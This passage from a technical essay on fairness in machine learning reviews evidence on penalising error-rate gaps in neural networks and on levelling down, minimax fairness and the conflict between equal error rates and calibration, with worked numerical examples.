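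Their penalty is the absolute correlation between the prediction and group membership among items that follow the rules. With two groups, this is the difference between the groups' average predictions, divided by the standard deviation of all predictions and multiplied by a factor that depends on the groups' sizes. The penalty is therefore a rescaled gap in soft FPRs.

Replacing a linear model with a small neural network reduced the ratio of one group's false positive rate to everyone else's from 2.62 to 1.44. Adding the penalty reduced it to 1.05. Adversarial training reached 1.04, but Beutel and colleagues preferred the penalty because adversarial training was unstable.

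Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, named this family of penalties MinDiff and replaced the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions of predictions. For two predictions p and q, it uses a similarity k that is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

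k(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)² / l²)

MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

The setting l determines how far apart two predictions must be to count as different. In an earlier example, every actual negative in group 0 scored 0.40, while half of those in group 1 scored 0.20 and half scored 0.60. The soft gap was zero, but the hard gap was 0.50. With l = 0.1, the value Prost and colleagues chose, the averages are 1, 0.50 and 0.02, so the MMD is about 1.46 out of a possible 2. The MMD therefore detects a difference that average predictions miss.

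On Adult, a network with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR gap of 0.12. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%, compared with 75% for a constant classifier. The correlation penalty never got the gap below 0.02, and at high weights its accuracy dropped to 65%, worse than the constant classifier. In one of Google's production systems, the ratio of the protected group's FPR to the majority's was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with the MMD penalty, with no loss of performance on the main task.

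These are the most encouraging results for neural networks, but the Adult network was small, and Prost and colleagues do not give the sizes of the production models. The Google work is also the closest of these studies to text moderation. Beutel and colleagues compare their task to removing abusive comments but do not say what kind of content the classifier judged. Neither paper tests a language model fine-tuned to classify comments. A large language model can memorise a small set of labelled comments, which is good reason to expect the same difficulty.

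### Larger networks

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested penalties on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They used 223,413 images from the CheXpert dataset and measured the difference in AUC between women and men, averaged over the five conditions.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
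| Equalised odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalised odds penalty on held-out data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data. The rise from 0.047 to 0.087 is weak evidence because the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them from women. If 20 of those women had a given condition and the true AUC was 0.80, the standard error of the women's AUC alone would be about 0.06. On the much larger validation set of about 45,000 images, the training penalty made no difference to the gap.

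The experiment is also an imperfect test of error-rate penalties because an AUC gap can persist when error rates are equal. The penalty also divided each group's soft errors by the size of the whole group, instead of by the number of people in it with the relevant true label. It can therefore be above zero when the error rates are equal but the base rates differ, as can Zafar and colleagues' covariance.

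Veldanda and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks of different widths (the number of channels in the first block) to recognise blond hair, with an MMD penalty on the FNR gap between men and women. Networks wider than about 11 could fit the training data perfectly. The table gives averages over ten runs on new photographs, with 95% confidence intervals for the gaps.

| Width | Fits training data perfectly? | FNR gap, no penalty | FNR gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 1.5 |
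|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 5.9 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 9 | No | 44.8 ± 1.7 | 42.4 ± 3.7 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 ± 1.8 | 41.3 ± 1.4 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 41.6 ± 2.7 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The penalty clearly helped only the smallest network, where it removed about a quarter of the gap. In the widest network it removed about one percentage point, well within the uncertainty. Perfect fit to the training data can't fully explain why the penalty did so little in larger networks, because the network of width 9 still made training errors and improved by only about two points.

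The contrast between small and large networks was sharper on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Heavier penalties substantially reduced the gap in small networks but had no effect in large ones.

### Keeping the penalty active

One remedy is to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

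- Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data has risen for some time.
- Weight decay penalises large parameters, as an ordinary regulariser does.
- Flooding sets a floor b for the ordinary loss by replacing the loss L with |L − b| + b. Whenever L falls below b, training pushes it back up, so some loss always remains.

They then chose a separate threshold for each sex, so that the FNR gap was at most ten percentage points, and compared the errors that remained:

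| Error on new photographs (%) | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| Penalty, λ = 1.5 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| Penalty and weak weight decay | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| Penalty and strong weight decay | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| Penalty and early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| Penalty and flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

The penalty on its own did not reduce the error at any of these widths. A developer who planned to adjust the thresholds anyway would have done at least as well without it. With early stopping or flooding, however, the widest network had the lowest error of all.

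Early stopping and flooding may account for part of that improvement, since the comparison includes no network that used them without the penalty. The penalty seems to have contributed too, because with early stopping, the widest network's error fell from 5.45% to 4.79% and then 4.70% as λ rose from 0.5 to 1.0 and 1.5. No method was best everywhere. On Waterbirds, flooding helped little, while early stopping and weight decay helped a great deal.

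The stopping rule also affected the error, which was 4.70% when training stopped according to the ordinary validation loss and 6.80% when the rule included the penalty.

Another remedy is to compute the penalty on held-out data, where the network still makes mistakes. This failed for Cherepanova and colleagues, probably because the network then learns from the held-out data too and can overfit the penalty. Held-out data are more useful for choosing λ and deciding when to stop training, since neither choice lets the network memorise individual examples.

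In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) limit how much of the model the penalty can change. They first train a network without a penalty and freeze it, then train a simpler correction that they add to the network's scores. They train the correction to minimise the change in the predictions plus λ times the fairness penalty. Like the network, the correction uses a person's features but not their group, so it can work where group thresholds are unavailable.

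For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this two-step method gives the same classifier as ordinary penalised training at every λ. In their experiments with neural networks, the two methods had similar trade-offs between error and fairness, but the two-step method did better when group membership was known for only a few people. In that setting, on the Adult dataset, MinDiff eliminated the gap in false positive rates on the training data while the gap on the test data kept growing.

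### Noise from small batches

Neural networks also make the penalty noisier, because they usually compute it on small batches. A random batch of 128 contains, on average, 6.4 members of a group that makes up 5% of the data. The number of true positives among them depends on the group's base rate:

| Base rate in the group | True positives per batch of 128 | Batches with none | True positives per batch of 1,024 |
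|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 53% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 28% | 10.2 |
| 50% | 3.20 | 4% | 25.6 |

With so few people, the penalty can push in the wrong direction. Suppose the true soft gap is 0.10, the predictions for true positives have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the batch contains one true positive from the small group and many from the other. The measured gap will have the wrong sign in about a third of such batches, and training on those batches will widen the true gap. With an absolute penalty, these steps are as strong as the correct ones. With 25 true positives from the small group, the sign would be wrong in only about 2% of batches.

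Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA. If Veldanda and colleagues drew their batches of 128 at random, the batches contained about 1.2 blond men on average, and 31% contained none. This may help explain why the penalty had so little effect even in some of the smaller networks.

Larger batches reduce the noise slowly. For the related task of matching two groups' score distributions, *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) reports that the error shrinks, like sampling error, in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of people from each group in a batch.

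Balanced sampling puts a fixed number of people from each combination of group and label in every batch, so it repeats people from rare combinations more often. If a training set of 12,800 people includes 128 true positives from the small group, and every batch of 128 must contain 16 of them, each one appears 12.5 times in 100 batches, while the average person appears once. The network may then memorise these people sooner, which brings back the original problem.

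A running average avoids the repetition by carrying information over from earlier batches. After each batch, the program can update its estimate of a group's soft rate:

estimate ← 0.9 × estimate + 0.1 × average in this batch

If the network changes slowly, the estimate is about as precise as an average over 19 batches, or about 24 people at 1.28 true positives per batch. This makes the sign and size of the gap much more reliable, although the gradient still comes only from the current batch. If a batch contains no true positives, the program keeps the old estimate. If the network changes quickly, the estimate is out of date.

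### Overlapping groups

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and equal error rates for each attribute do not guarantee equal rates for their combinations. Suppose each cell of this table has 100 people whose true label is negative:

| FPR | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Women | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Penalties on the gaps in false positive rate by sex and by race would both be zero, even though Black men and white women are wrongly flagged at three times the rate of white men and Black women.

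Penalising gaps between every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands make 10 groups if each attribute is treated separately, but 32 if they are combined. Those 32 combinations form 496 pairs, each with an FPR gap and an FNR gap. Three more yes-or-no attributes would bring the totals to 16 separate groups and 256 combinations.

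Penalising the gap for one attribute may not reduce the gap for another. When Beutel and colleagues penalised the gap for one group of users, a second group's FPR ratio fell only from 1.37 to 1.31. Penalising both gaps lowered the second ratio to 1.11, but that group's own FPR did not fall. In Cherepanova and colleagues' X-ray experiments, penalising the difference in average loss between the sexes cut the sex gap in AUC for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew.

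*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* puts the groups from all three attributes (age, sex and race) in one list and penalises only the worst. For each batch, the program:

1. Finds the group whose true positives have the lowest average predicted probability, which suggests missed diagnoses.
2. Compares that group's lowest-scoring true positives with the highest-scoring true negatives from all groups, and adds a penalty unless the positives score sufficiently higher.
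3. Does the reverse for the group whose true negatives have the highest average probability, which suggests false alarms.

Unlike a gap penalty, this penalty does not reward extra mistakes in the groups the network already classifies well. It also stays above zero for a while after the network stops making mistakes, because it compares scores using a smooth maximum and minimum, which add up contributions from many images. For example, if a batch has 30 true negatives that each score −2, and the worst group has five true positives that each score +2, every decision is correct at a threshold of zero, but the first part of the penalty is still about 1.0. It reaches zero only when the two sets of scores are about five points apart.

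The researchers tested the method on detecting glaucoma in 3,300 eye scans and three conditions in 82,282 chest X-rays. They repeated each experiment with six random seeds. To measure disparity, they divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, once for the true positive rate and once for the false positive rate, and subtracted the average of the two ratios from 1.

| | Age | Race | Sex | Average | AUC |
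|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans, no penalty | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.261 | 0.354 | 0.845 |
| Eye scans, worst-group penalty | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.839 |
| X-rays, no penalty | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.112 | 0.254 | 0.749 |
| X-rays, worst-group penalty | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.054 | 0.127 | 0.742 |

The average disparity fell by 36% on the eye scans and by half on the X-rays, with almost no loss of AUC. Disparity here measures relative differences between groups' rates, not gaps in percentage points. If two groups had true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.85 and false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the disparity would be 0.28, although both gaps are only 0.05.

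The worst-group penalty produced a lower average disparity than five other fairness methods on both datasets. On the X-ray dataset, the difference between it and the best of the five (0.127 against 0.154) was smaller than the standard error of that method's result. None of the five directly penalised the difference in error rates between groups, so the comparison does not show that targeting the worst group works better than penalising that difference.

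Each group in the list is also defined by a single attribute, such as being a woman or being over 60. The researchers argue that the penalty should help people who belong to several badly served groups, because their images contribute most to the penalty, but they report no error rates for combinations of groups. The eye scans would allow only a rough check, because two age bands, three racial groups and two sexes make 12 combinations with an average of 275 scans each. A batch of 64 contains about three true positives from each combination.

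With many small groups, the worst one in a batch is often worst only by chance. Suppose 128 true positives are spread evenly over 32 combinations, and the predictions in every combination have the same true average and a standard deviation of 0.25. The lowest batch average will then be about 0.26 below the true average. The penalty would concentrate on a different group in almost every batch, although none of them is worse off. Running averages would help here too.

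For medical images, Franco and colleagues suggest counting a smaller disparity as an improvement only if the overall AUC falls by no more than 0.02, a margin they set in advance. Their variance penalty lowered a neural network's AUC on chest X-rays from 0.805 to 0.797, a drop within the margin and much smaller than the variation between random seeds. The rule is a useful safeguard, but it does not protect every group, because one group's AUC can fall sharply while the overall AUC hardly changes.

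### Biased labels

A penalty uses the training labels to determine what counts as an error. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests what happens when those labels are worse for one group. In segmentation, a network classifies every pixel, for example as face or background. The usual measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct shapes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

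The researchers shrank the outlines in half of the women's training images and left the men's unchanged. They also used microscope images of cells, where they gave one group looser outlines. In a third set, of skin lesions, they gave half of the images of darker skin outlines from less precise annotators. The table shows the average IoU and the gap between groups, measured against the better outlines.

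| | Faces: IoU | Gap | Cells: IoU | Gap | Skin lesions: IoU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.1 | 5.5 | 91.2 | 4.4 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 93.0 | 5.7 | 91.9 | 3.6 | 79.8 | 13.9 |
| Group-conditioned network | 96.8 | 0.5 | 91.8 | 3.6 | 85.8 | 6.7 |

The penalty did nothing useful on the faces. It calculated the error rates from the shrunken outlines, so a network that learned to draw women's faces too small would have looked accurate for both sexes.

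On the skin lesions, the gap fell by 5.7 points, but the average IoU also fell by 1.9 points. Results for lighter skin must therefore have worsened by between 1.9 and 7.6 points, depending on how the average weights the two groups. Reporting only the gap would have hidden this decline.

The researchers' own method, a group-conditioned network, learns each group's style of outline during training and then applies the more reliable group's style to everyone. It did much better on the faces and skin lesions, but using it requires knowing which group has the better labels.

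Biased labels also distort the test results. When the researchers increased the share of women's images with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against those outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Before penalising a gap, a developer should have experts relabel a sample from each group.

### Layers that guarantee a limit

A recent alternative builds the limit into the network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that replaces the outputs for a batch with the closest set of outputs that meets the limit. Gradients can pass through this layer, so the rest of the network adapts to it during training.

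Suppose the average output is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, and the limit on the difference is 0.1. If the groups are the same size, the layer subtracts 0.1 from every output in group 0 and adds 0.1 to every output in group 1. If the batch has 90 people from group 0 and 10 from group 1, it subtracts 0.02 and adds 0.18, because shifting the smaller group further changes the outputs less overall.

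Troxell and colleagues compared this layer with penalties and with a simpler method that trains an ordinary network and then adjusts its outputs. They used five types of network to recognise smiles in CelebA and to judge whether people in FairFace are over 30. The limit applied to differences in average score between groups defined by race and sex, including combinations of the two on FairFace. All the methods met this limit. The table shows accuracy for two of the networks.

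| | Smiles: Swin-T | Smiles: ResNet-18 | Age: Swin-T | Age: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 91.8% | 90.4% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Adjustment after training | 88.8% | 88.5% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| Penalty | 50.1% | 50.0% | 55.1% | 55.0% |

The penalised networks were useless, but the test was almost impossible for them to pass. The limits were 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace, in units of score. Even if two groups had the same average score in the population, their averages in a test set would differ by chance. With 10,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the typical difference would be about 0.02, or 20 times the CelebA limit. The fairness layer can meet the limit because it adjusts the same outputs on which the researchers check it. A penalty stops acting when training ends, so it can reliably meet such a limit only by making the network give everyone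 nearly the same score.

The comparison with adjustment after training is fairer because both methods change the final outputs. The layer was 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than adjustment after training across all five networks and both tasks. This is evidence for training a network with its final adjustment in place, at least when the limit is very strict.

Separate experiments on 32 artificial regression datasets used a more realistic limit of 0.05 on the gap. Models trained with penalties still often exceeded this limit on new data, even though Troxell and colleagues had chosen the penalty weights using validation data. With batches of 2,000, there were 11 violations, and in seven the gap was about seven times the limit.

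The layer shifts outputs by group, so it has to know each person's group when it makes a decision, as group thresholds do. A person's result also depends on who else is in the batch. And if the mix of groups varies between batches, the overall gap can exceed the limit even when every batch meets it. Suppose one batch has 90 people from group 0 and ten from group 1, all with an output of 0.2, and another has ten from group 0 and 90 from group 1, all with an output of 0.8. Neither batch has a gap, but the overall averages are 0.26 for group 0 and 0.74 for group 1. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues therefore use an adjustable multiplier that lets single batches exceed the limit while keeping the long-run average of the batch gaps within it.

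A more basic obstacle to equalised odds is that the layer needs the true labels of the people in the batch to limit the gap in false positive rates, and for new people those labels are what the network is meant to predict. The layer can impose equalised odds on labelled training data, but for new decisions it can guarantee only conditions that do not depend on the true label, such as equal average scores.

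## Are equal error rates the right aim?

A gap in error rates can close because the worse-off group's errors fall or because the other group's errors rise, and a penalty on the gap falls by the same amount either way. The invented classifier from the first section has an FPR of 0.15 in group 0 and 0.30 in group 1. Training could equalise these rates by wrongly flagging 90 more people in group 0, which would help nobody in group 1. Overall error would rise by 90/2,000 = 0.045 and the FPR penalty would fall to zero, so the new classifier would have a lower objective than the original for any λ₁ above 0.3.

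### Who gains when a gap closes

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that most fairness methods do this by default. They imagine a cancer-screening system with a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. A hospital can raise the lower rate by flagging more borderline Black patients, though this will lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after the hospital has flagged as many as it can accept, it can equalise the rates only by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors will then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient will be better off.

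This happens because equality does not specify the common error rate, so training settles on the one that maximises accuracy. Reversing a borderline prediction lowers accuracy only slightly, because the prediction was barely better than a guess. Both groups have borderline cases, so changing some decisions in each equalises the rates with the least loss of accuracy. The best penalised classifier for equal opportunity, described earlier, works this way. At λ = 0.1, its threshold fell to 0.40 in one group and rose to 0.60 in the other.

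Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult dataset with deeper decision trees, equalising the rates of positive decisions, true positives and true negatives in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. They concede that this alone does not show that the better-off group's loss was avoidable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured the exchange on a larger scale, with eight fairness methods and 32 combinations of task and model on tabular data. A positive decision was the favourable one throughout. These are the average rates before and after post-processing for equalised odds:

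| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, privileged group | 0.704 | 0.660 |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 0.605 | 0.631 |
| FPR, privileged group | 0.334 | 0.323 |
| FPR, unprivileged group | 0.229 | 0.287 |

The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.10 to 0.03, and more than three fifths of the reduction came from qualified people in the privileged group losing favourable decisions. The gap in false positive rates closed mainly because unqualified people in the unprivileged group gained favourable decisions. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, since one group does benefit. They found it with all eight methods, none of which penalises the error-rate gap directly. When they applied the strongest method only to the unprivileged group, that group kept its gains and the privileged group lost nothing. The overall share of favourable decisions was only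 0.01 higher, on average, than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender with money to spare could make these extra favourable decisions, but a university with a fixed number of places could not.

Penalised training gave worse results on medical records. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, using three databases that ranged from about 26,000 patients to eight million. For each combination, they penalised differences between groups in either the average prediction or the whole distribution of predictions (measured by maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD), with ten penalty weights from 0.001 to 10.

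With few exceptions, raising the weight on a penalty for equal opportunity or equalised odds steadily worsened the predictions for every group, as measured by AUC, average precision and cross-entropy. Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. In a model of readmission, one such penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. In another model of readmission, the heaviest equal opportunity penalty left a larger difference between the sexes than training without a penalty.

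Some of this damage may come from how Pfohl and colleagues trained the networks. They kept the settings that suited the unpenalised model and used a loss that included the penalty to decide when to stop training, which also led to more errors in Veldanda and colleagues' experiments. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that constrained training might have done less damage. Their results are good evidence against adding a penalty to an existing clinical model without changing anything else.

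*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared existing fairness methods on CelebA and found that all of them lowered accuracy even for the worst-served group. The researchers attribute this to the problem described earlier, that large networks fit their training data perfectly. Their own method generates new training faces by blending existing ones. With 10,000 real training images, it raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%, averaged over 32 tasks, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. These gains are tiny, but a developer who judged the method by the gap would have rejected it even though it improved accuracy for the worse-served sex.

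Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, also found levelling down with group thresholds. On four prediction tasks from US census surveys, thresholds chosen for equalised odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two true labels equally, fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination. The thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex by at least one point in about 15,000 cases, but accuracy stayed within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of them.

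This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's finding that post-processing matches or beats other fairness methods on data from the same surveys. They compared ways of reaching a given gap in error rates, and the method that loses the least accuracy can still lose a lot.

A similar problem has arisen in practice, though with exposure to advertisements instead of error rates. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts the delivery of some advertisements to even out who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the adjustment reduced the measured disparity but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

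Whether a loss to the better-off group is acceptable depends partly on what is being distributed. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down can be fair where people compete for something scarce and one group has an unearned advantage. That defence does not apply to cancer screening, because detecting one patient's cancer takes nothing from another patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider the meaning of levelling down, which is making groups equal by leaving the better-off group worse off. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black residents were formally equal but still had no public pool to use. Benton County in Oregon also levelled down when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry,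 but it did so temporarily and in support of the excluded group. A training penalty has no such purpose unless the developer gives it one, and Mittelstadt and colleagues found that developers rarely discuss this.

### Limiting the worst rate

The obvious alternative is to reduce the errors of the worst-served group and ignore the gap. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the classifier whose highest group error is as low as possible. Their method repeats two steps:

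1. Train a classifier on a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, starting with weights proportional to the groups' sizes.
2. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows with its error, so that badly served groups count for more in the next round.

The final rule picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. The weights on errors never become negative, so adding errors never lowers the training loss. A heavy enough penalty on the gap in error rates, by contrast, can give some people's errors a negative weight.

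The minimax rule minimises the highest group error, so no group does worse under it than it would if all groups had equal errors. If any group did, the equal-error classifier would have a lower maximum error, and minimax training would have produced that classifier instead. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax classifier's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325. Agarwal and colleagues' method, set to equalise the errors, gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39. Both methods used the same kind of linear classifier, and the errors were measured on the training data.

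Overall error can hide the problem that started the COMPAS dispute, however, as it does for the invented classifier. Minimising the highest FPR does not work either, because a classifier that clears everybody brings it to zero. Diana and colleagues therefore minimise overall error while keeping every group's FPR below a cap, γ. The same aim can take the form of a penalty:

loss(θ) + λ · Σ max(0, FPRₖ(θ) − γ)

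where the sum runs over the groups k. With γ = 0.20, the invented classifier's penalty is 0.10λ, all of it from group 1. Raising group 0's FPR from 0.15 can only leave the penalty unchanged or increase it. The formula still needs a surrogate for the FPR, and a large network could still bring it to zero on the training data alone.

A strict cap on the false positive rate (FPR) makes a classifier less accurate. The most accurate classifier that Diana and colleagues trained on COMPAS had an FPR of about 0.37 in its worst group. With a cap of 0.05, overall error was 0.39, only five percentage points lower than the 0.44 they got when they allowed no false positives at all. The people that the classifier no longer flags under the 0.05 cap include many who went on to reoffend.

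Mittelstadt and colleagues propose the reverse, a minimum rate that every group must reach. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers require, for example, a true positive rate of at least 0.7 in every group. The drawback is again lower accuracy. On the Adult dataset, Mittelstadt and colleagues found that minimum rates typically gave lower accuracy than equality constraints for the same remaining gap, because developers could no longer narrow the gap by worsening the better-off group's results, which reduces accuracy less. Their charts use training data, and their method adjusts the threshold for each group separately.

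Minimum rates also tend to require more positive decisions, which a hospital with a fixed number of scanners cannot always make. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes the levelling down that such limits force on a decision-maker from the levelling down that fairness methods add. Somebody has to choose the minimum, and a minimum of 0.7 permits one group to have a rate of 0.70 and another 0.95, which many people would still call unfair. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that an earlier proposal to put the worst-off group first gave no reason for applying that principle to groups.

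### The conflict with calibration

Equalising error rates also changes what a score or a flag means. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive. The corresponding measure for decisions is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right. Northpointe based its defence of COMPAS on PPV.

PPV and the two error rates are tied together by arithmetic. Take N people with base rate p. The classifier correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of actual negatives, (1 − p)N, gives

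FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3 in both groups, the FPR must be 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. No training method can equalise the FPRs while keeping PPV and the FNR at those values. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relation to explain the COMPAS figures. The rates ProPublica reported imply that about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If both groups had had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.38, their FPRs would have been about 0.42 and 0.26, a gap roughly three quarters as large as the one ProPublica found.

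A developer can keep PPV equal and equalise one error rate by letting the other differ between groups. In the example, both groups can have a PPV of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.13, but the classifier must miss 70% of the actual positives in the group with the higher base rate, instead of 30%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of actual positives and y that of actual negatives. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so

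y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

A penalty on soft rates pushes x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same x and y can satisfy the equation in both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that approximate versions of these conditions can hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Suppose actual positives have the same average score, x, in both groups, and actual negatives have the same average score, y. The groups' average scores then differ by (x − y) times the difference in base rates, but calibration requires them to differ by the full difference in base rates. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and x − y is 0.4, the average scores differ by 8 percentage points instead of 20, so the errors in the two averages must add up to at least 12 points. With base rates of 0.50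 and 0.48, the minimum would be 1.2 points.

Without a penalty, Pfohl and colleagues' neural network for predicting readmission at Stanford's hospitals overestimated the average risk by less than 0.8 percentage points in every racial and ethnic group. About 5% of patients in each group were readmitted. Across their models, penalising differences in error rates generally made the predicted risks less accurate within groups. In some models, but not all, it also made the same predicted risk correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

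For yes-or-no decisions, the effect appears in PPV. Replacing the invented classifier with the alternative with equal error rates of 0.23 lowers PPV from 76% to 69% in group 0 and raises it from 81% to 83% in group 1. A judge who knew this would have reason to give less weight to a flag in group 0, which would partly undo the equalisation. The objection is weaker where a computer makes the decision and nobody reads the score. Group thresholds also avoid part of the problem because they leave the scores calibrated.

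### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The conflict would matter less if one of the two measures had no moral weight, and several writers have argued that error rates have none. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, observe that a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within it. Suppose everyone's chance of reoffending is either 20% or 70%, and a classifier that knows these chances flags everyone at 70%:

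| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk | 600 | 200 |
| People at 70% risk | 400 | 800 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The classifier treats people with the same risk the same way, whatever their group, yet group 1's FPR is three times as high. To equalise the rates, it would have to flag some people at 20% risk or clear some at 70%, and choose them by group. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer applying a single threshold to the best available estimate of each person's risk.

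Error rates can also converge without any change to the classifier or to its decisions about people already in the data. If the police arrested another 1,000 people from group 1 who were all at 20% risk, the classifier would clear all of them. Group 1's FPR would fall to 0.20 and its FNR would rise to 0.30, matching group 0.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the classifier knows the true risks. A real score is an estimate based on the features someone chose to record. Suppose that half of the 800 people scored at 70% risk are actually at 95% and half at 45%, and that a feature nobody collected would distinguish them. With that feature, the classifier would clear the lower-risk half, and group 1's FPR would fall from 0.60 to 0.05, though its FNR would rise to 0.37. Both versions are calibrated, so checking calibration would not reveal that the first was needlessly crude.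 Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and warn that a lender could deliberately use coarse information to disadvantage a group while keeping its scores calibrated.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses a thought experiment in which each person's true risk is known. In one version, 40 people are split between two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Room A has twelve coins at 0.75 and eight at 0.125, and room B has ten at 0.6 and ten at 0.4. A predictor predicts heads for every coin above 0.5. The expected base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the expected FPR is 0.30 in room A and 0.40 in room B, and the expected FNR is 0.10 and 0.40 respectively. Nobody could predict better, and the predictor ignores which room each person is in. Hedden concludes that equal error rates cannot be a necessary condition of fairness, and that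 among the usual statistical criteria only calibration within groups could be one.

Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about false positive rates, which he considers morally irrelevant. The table above supports him to some extent. In both groups, the classifier flags every innocent person it places at 70% and no innocent person it places at 20%. So no innocent member of group 1 runs a 0.60 risk of being flagged, even though the group's FPR is 0.60.

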